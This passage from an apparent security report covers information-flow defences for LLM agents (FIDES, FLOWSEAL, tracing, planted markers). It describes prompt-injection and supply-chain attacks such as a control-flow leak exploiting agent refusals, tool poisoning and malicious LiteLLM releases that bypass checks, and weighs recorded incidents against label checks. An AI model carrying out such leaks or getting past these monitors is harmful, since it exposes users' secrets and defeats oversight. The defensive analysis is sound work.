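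FIDES doesn't guarantee protection against implicit flows. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the weaker guarantee gives least protection where data and control are interchangeable, and that attackers can make leaks through control flow efficient. Language models fit that description well, because the text they read can determine what they do. The calculus is a small programming language for agents in which labels also cover the program's choices.

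*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a leak of this kind. An attacker gives an agent a page of true and false statements about someone and asks it to clean up the page. The attacker learns which statements are true by seeing which ones the agent refuses to delete.

FLOWSEAL runs outside the agent's conversation and checks every attempt to write or share data, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the check. In tests with real Gmail and Notion services, it reduced leakage from this attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defence. Across all tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. However, FLOWSEAL uses a separate language model to judge whether a proposed output discloses a protected record, which can introduce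 kinds of error that comparing labels can't.

### Outside services and code below the checks

Labels usually don't follow data outside the company. An outside service may store the data, combine it with other data or send it on, and its replies arrive without labels. The company can protect the agent from bad instructions by treating every reply as untrusted, but it can protect secrets only by limiting what it sends.

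The checks also rely on tools working as described. Costa, Kolluri, Shim and their colleagues all trust the tools' code, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for both malicious instructions in a tool's name or description and malicious code inside the tool. If a company labeled outside descriptions as untrusted, the agent's record would be untrusted from the start, because the agent has to read them to choose a tool.

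Malicious code in the agent's own process is a worse problem for data tracking. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 sent out credentials without asking the agent to call a tool, so CaMeL's interpreter or FIDES's checks would have had no tool call to examine. Code with enough access could also change the labels or turn off the checks. Denning recognised a similar limit in 1976, which is that checking a program's code can't verify flows the program doesn't specify, such as those caused by a defect in the language's implementation.

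The best defense is a second check that the malicious code can't reach, such as a network gateway outside the container. A gateway can block unknown destinations, but it usually monitors whole connections, often encrypted, and can't identify which bytes came from the document store.

### Tracing requests and planting markers

A company that can't label its data can still trace its requests by giving each expense claim a random identifier, which every component logs and passes on. An investigator can then search for that identifier and find the email, the model calls, the database query, the trace sent to the vendor and the payment, in order. Qi and colleagues recommend logging at every stage of an agent's work, including planning and learning.

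Tracing is weaker than labelling because it records an action without deciding whether to allow it. A trace can also show that the agent read an email before making a payment, but not that the email caused the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) stresses that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content, and describes Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the inputs to sensitive tools.

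Tracking often stops at an outside service, which may ignore the identifier or keep its logs private. A malicious library won't use the identifier, but a missing identifier can be a clue. If the network gateway records a connection that matches no request, someone should find out which program made it.

Planted markers can show whether particular data escaped. The company invents an employee with an account number that appears nowhere else, submits a test claim for that employee, and searches the logs, emails and the vendor's dashboard for the number. A match outside the payment system is strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a component may have paraphrased or encrypted the data, or sent it somewhere the company can't search.

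A marker can also be a fake credential that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. This can expose theft by code that the label checks don't cover. In the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, the attacker soon began testing stolen Amazon credentials, so a fake one among them might have given early warning. The alarm would still have come after the attacker had the real credentials.

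A complete trace creates its own risk because it gathers data from many layers in one place. Recording identifiers, labels and variable names is safer than recording the data itself. Replacing an account number with its hash gives little protection if the number has only eight digits, since an attacker can hash all 100 million possibilities and look for a match. Even a log of refused actions can leak data. Denning describes how a program could deliberately break a rule x times to communicate the secret number x to anyone who can read the log.

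### Leaks found and compromises missed

Label tracking is a good method for finding and stopping data leakage between layers, provided that the data has the right labels and passes through the checks. It is not a method for finding supply-chain compromise, although it can limit what some compromised components obtain. Applied to the recorded cases, it would probably have had these effects:

| Case | Would label checks have stopped it? |
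|---|---|
| Cross-tool harvesting | Yes, if the label on the user's address excluded the malicious tool |
| EchoLeak | Only if the checks covered replies to the user, which FIDES treats as harmless by default |
| Mixpanel breach | No, because OpenAI had chosen to give Mixpanel the data |
| postmark-mcp | No, because the server added the hidden recipient after the agent's tool call |
| Cloned skills | Only when the agent sent the credentials through a checked tool, and not when a script sent them directly |
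| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No, because the malicious code bypassed the agent's tools |

Data tracking is strong against leaks and attacks on data, but it helps with only some of the model's honest mistakes. The model invented the expenses rule while processing an employee's claim, so the saved text would have been labeled "untrusted". A person asked to approve the payment could then have seen that the "policy" was not an official document. But if the model had invented the same rule after reading only trusted documents, the label would have been "trusted".
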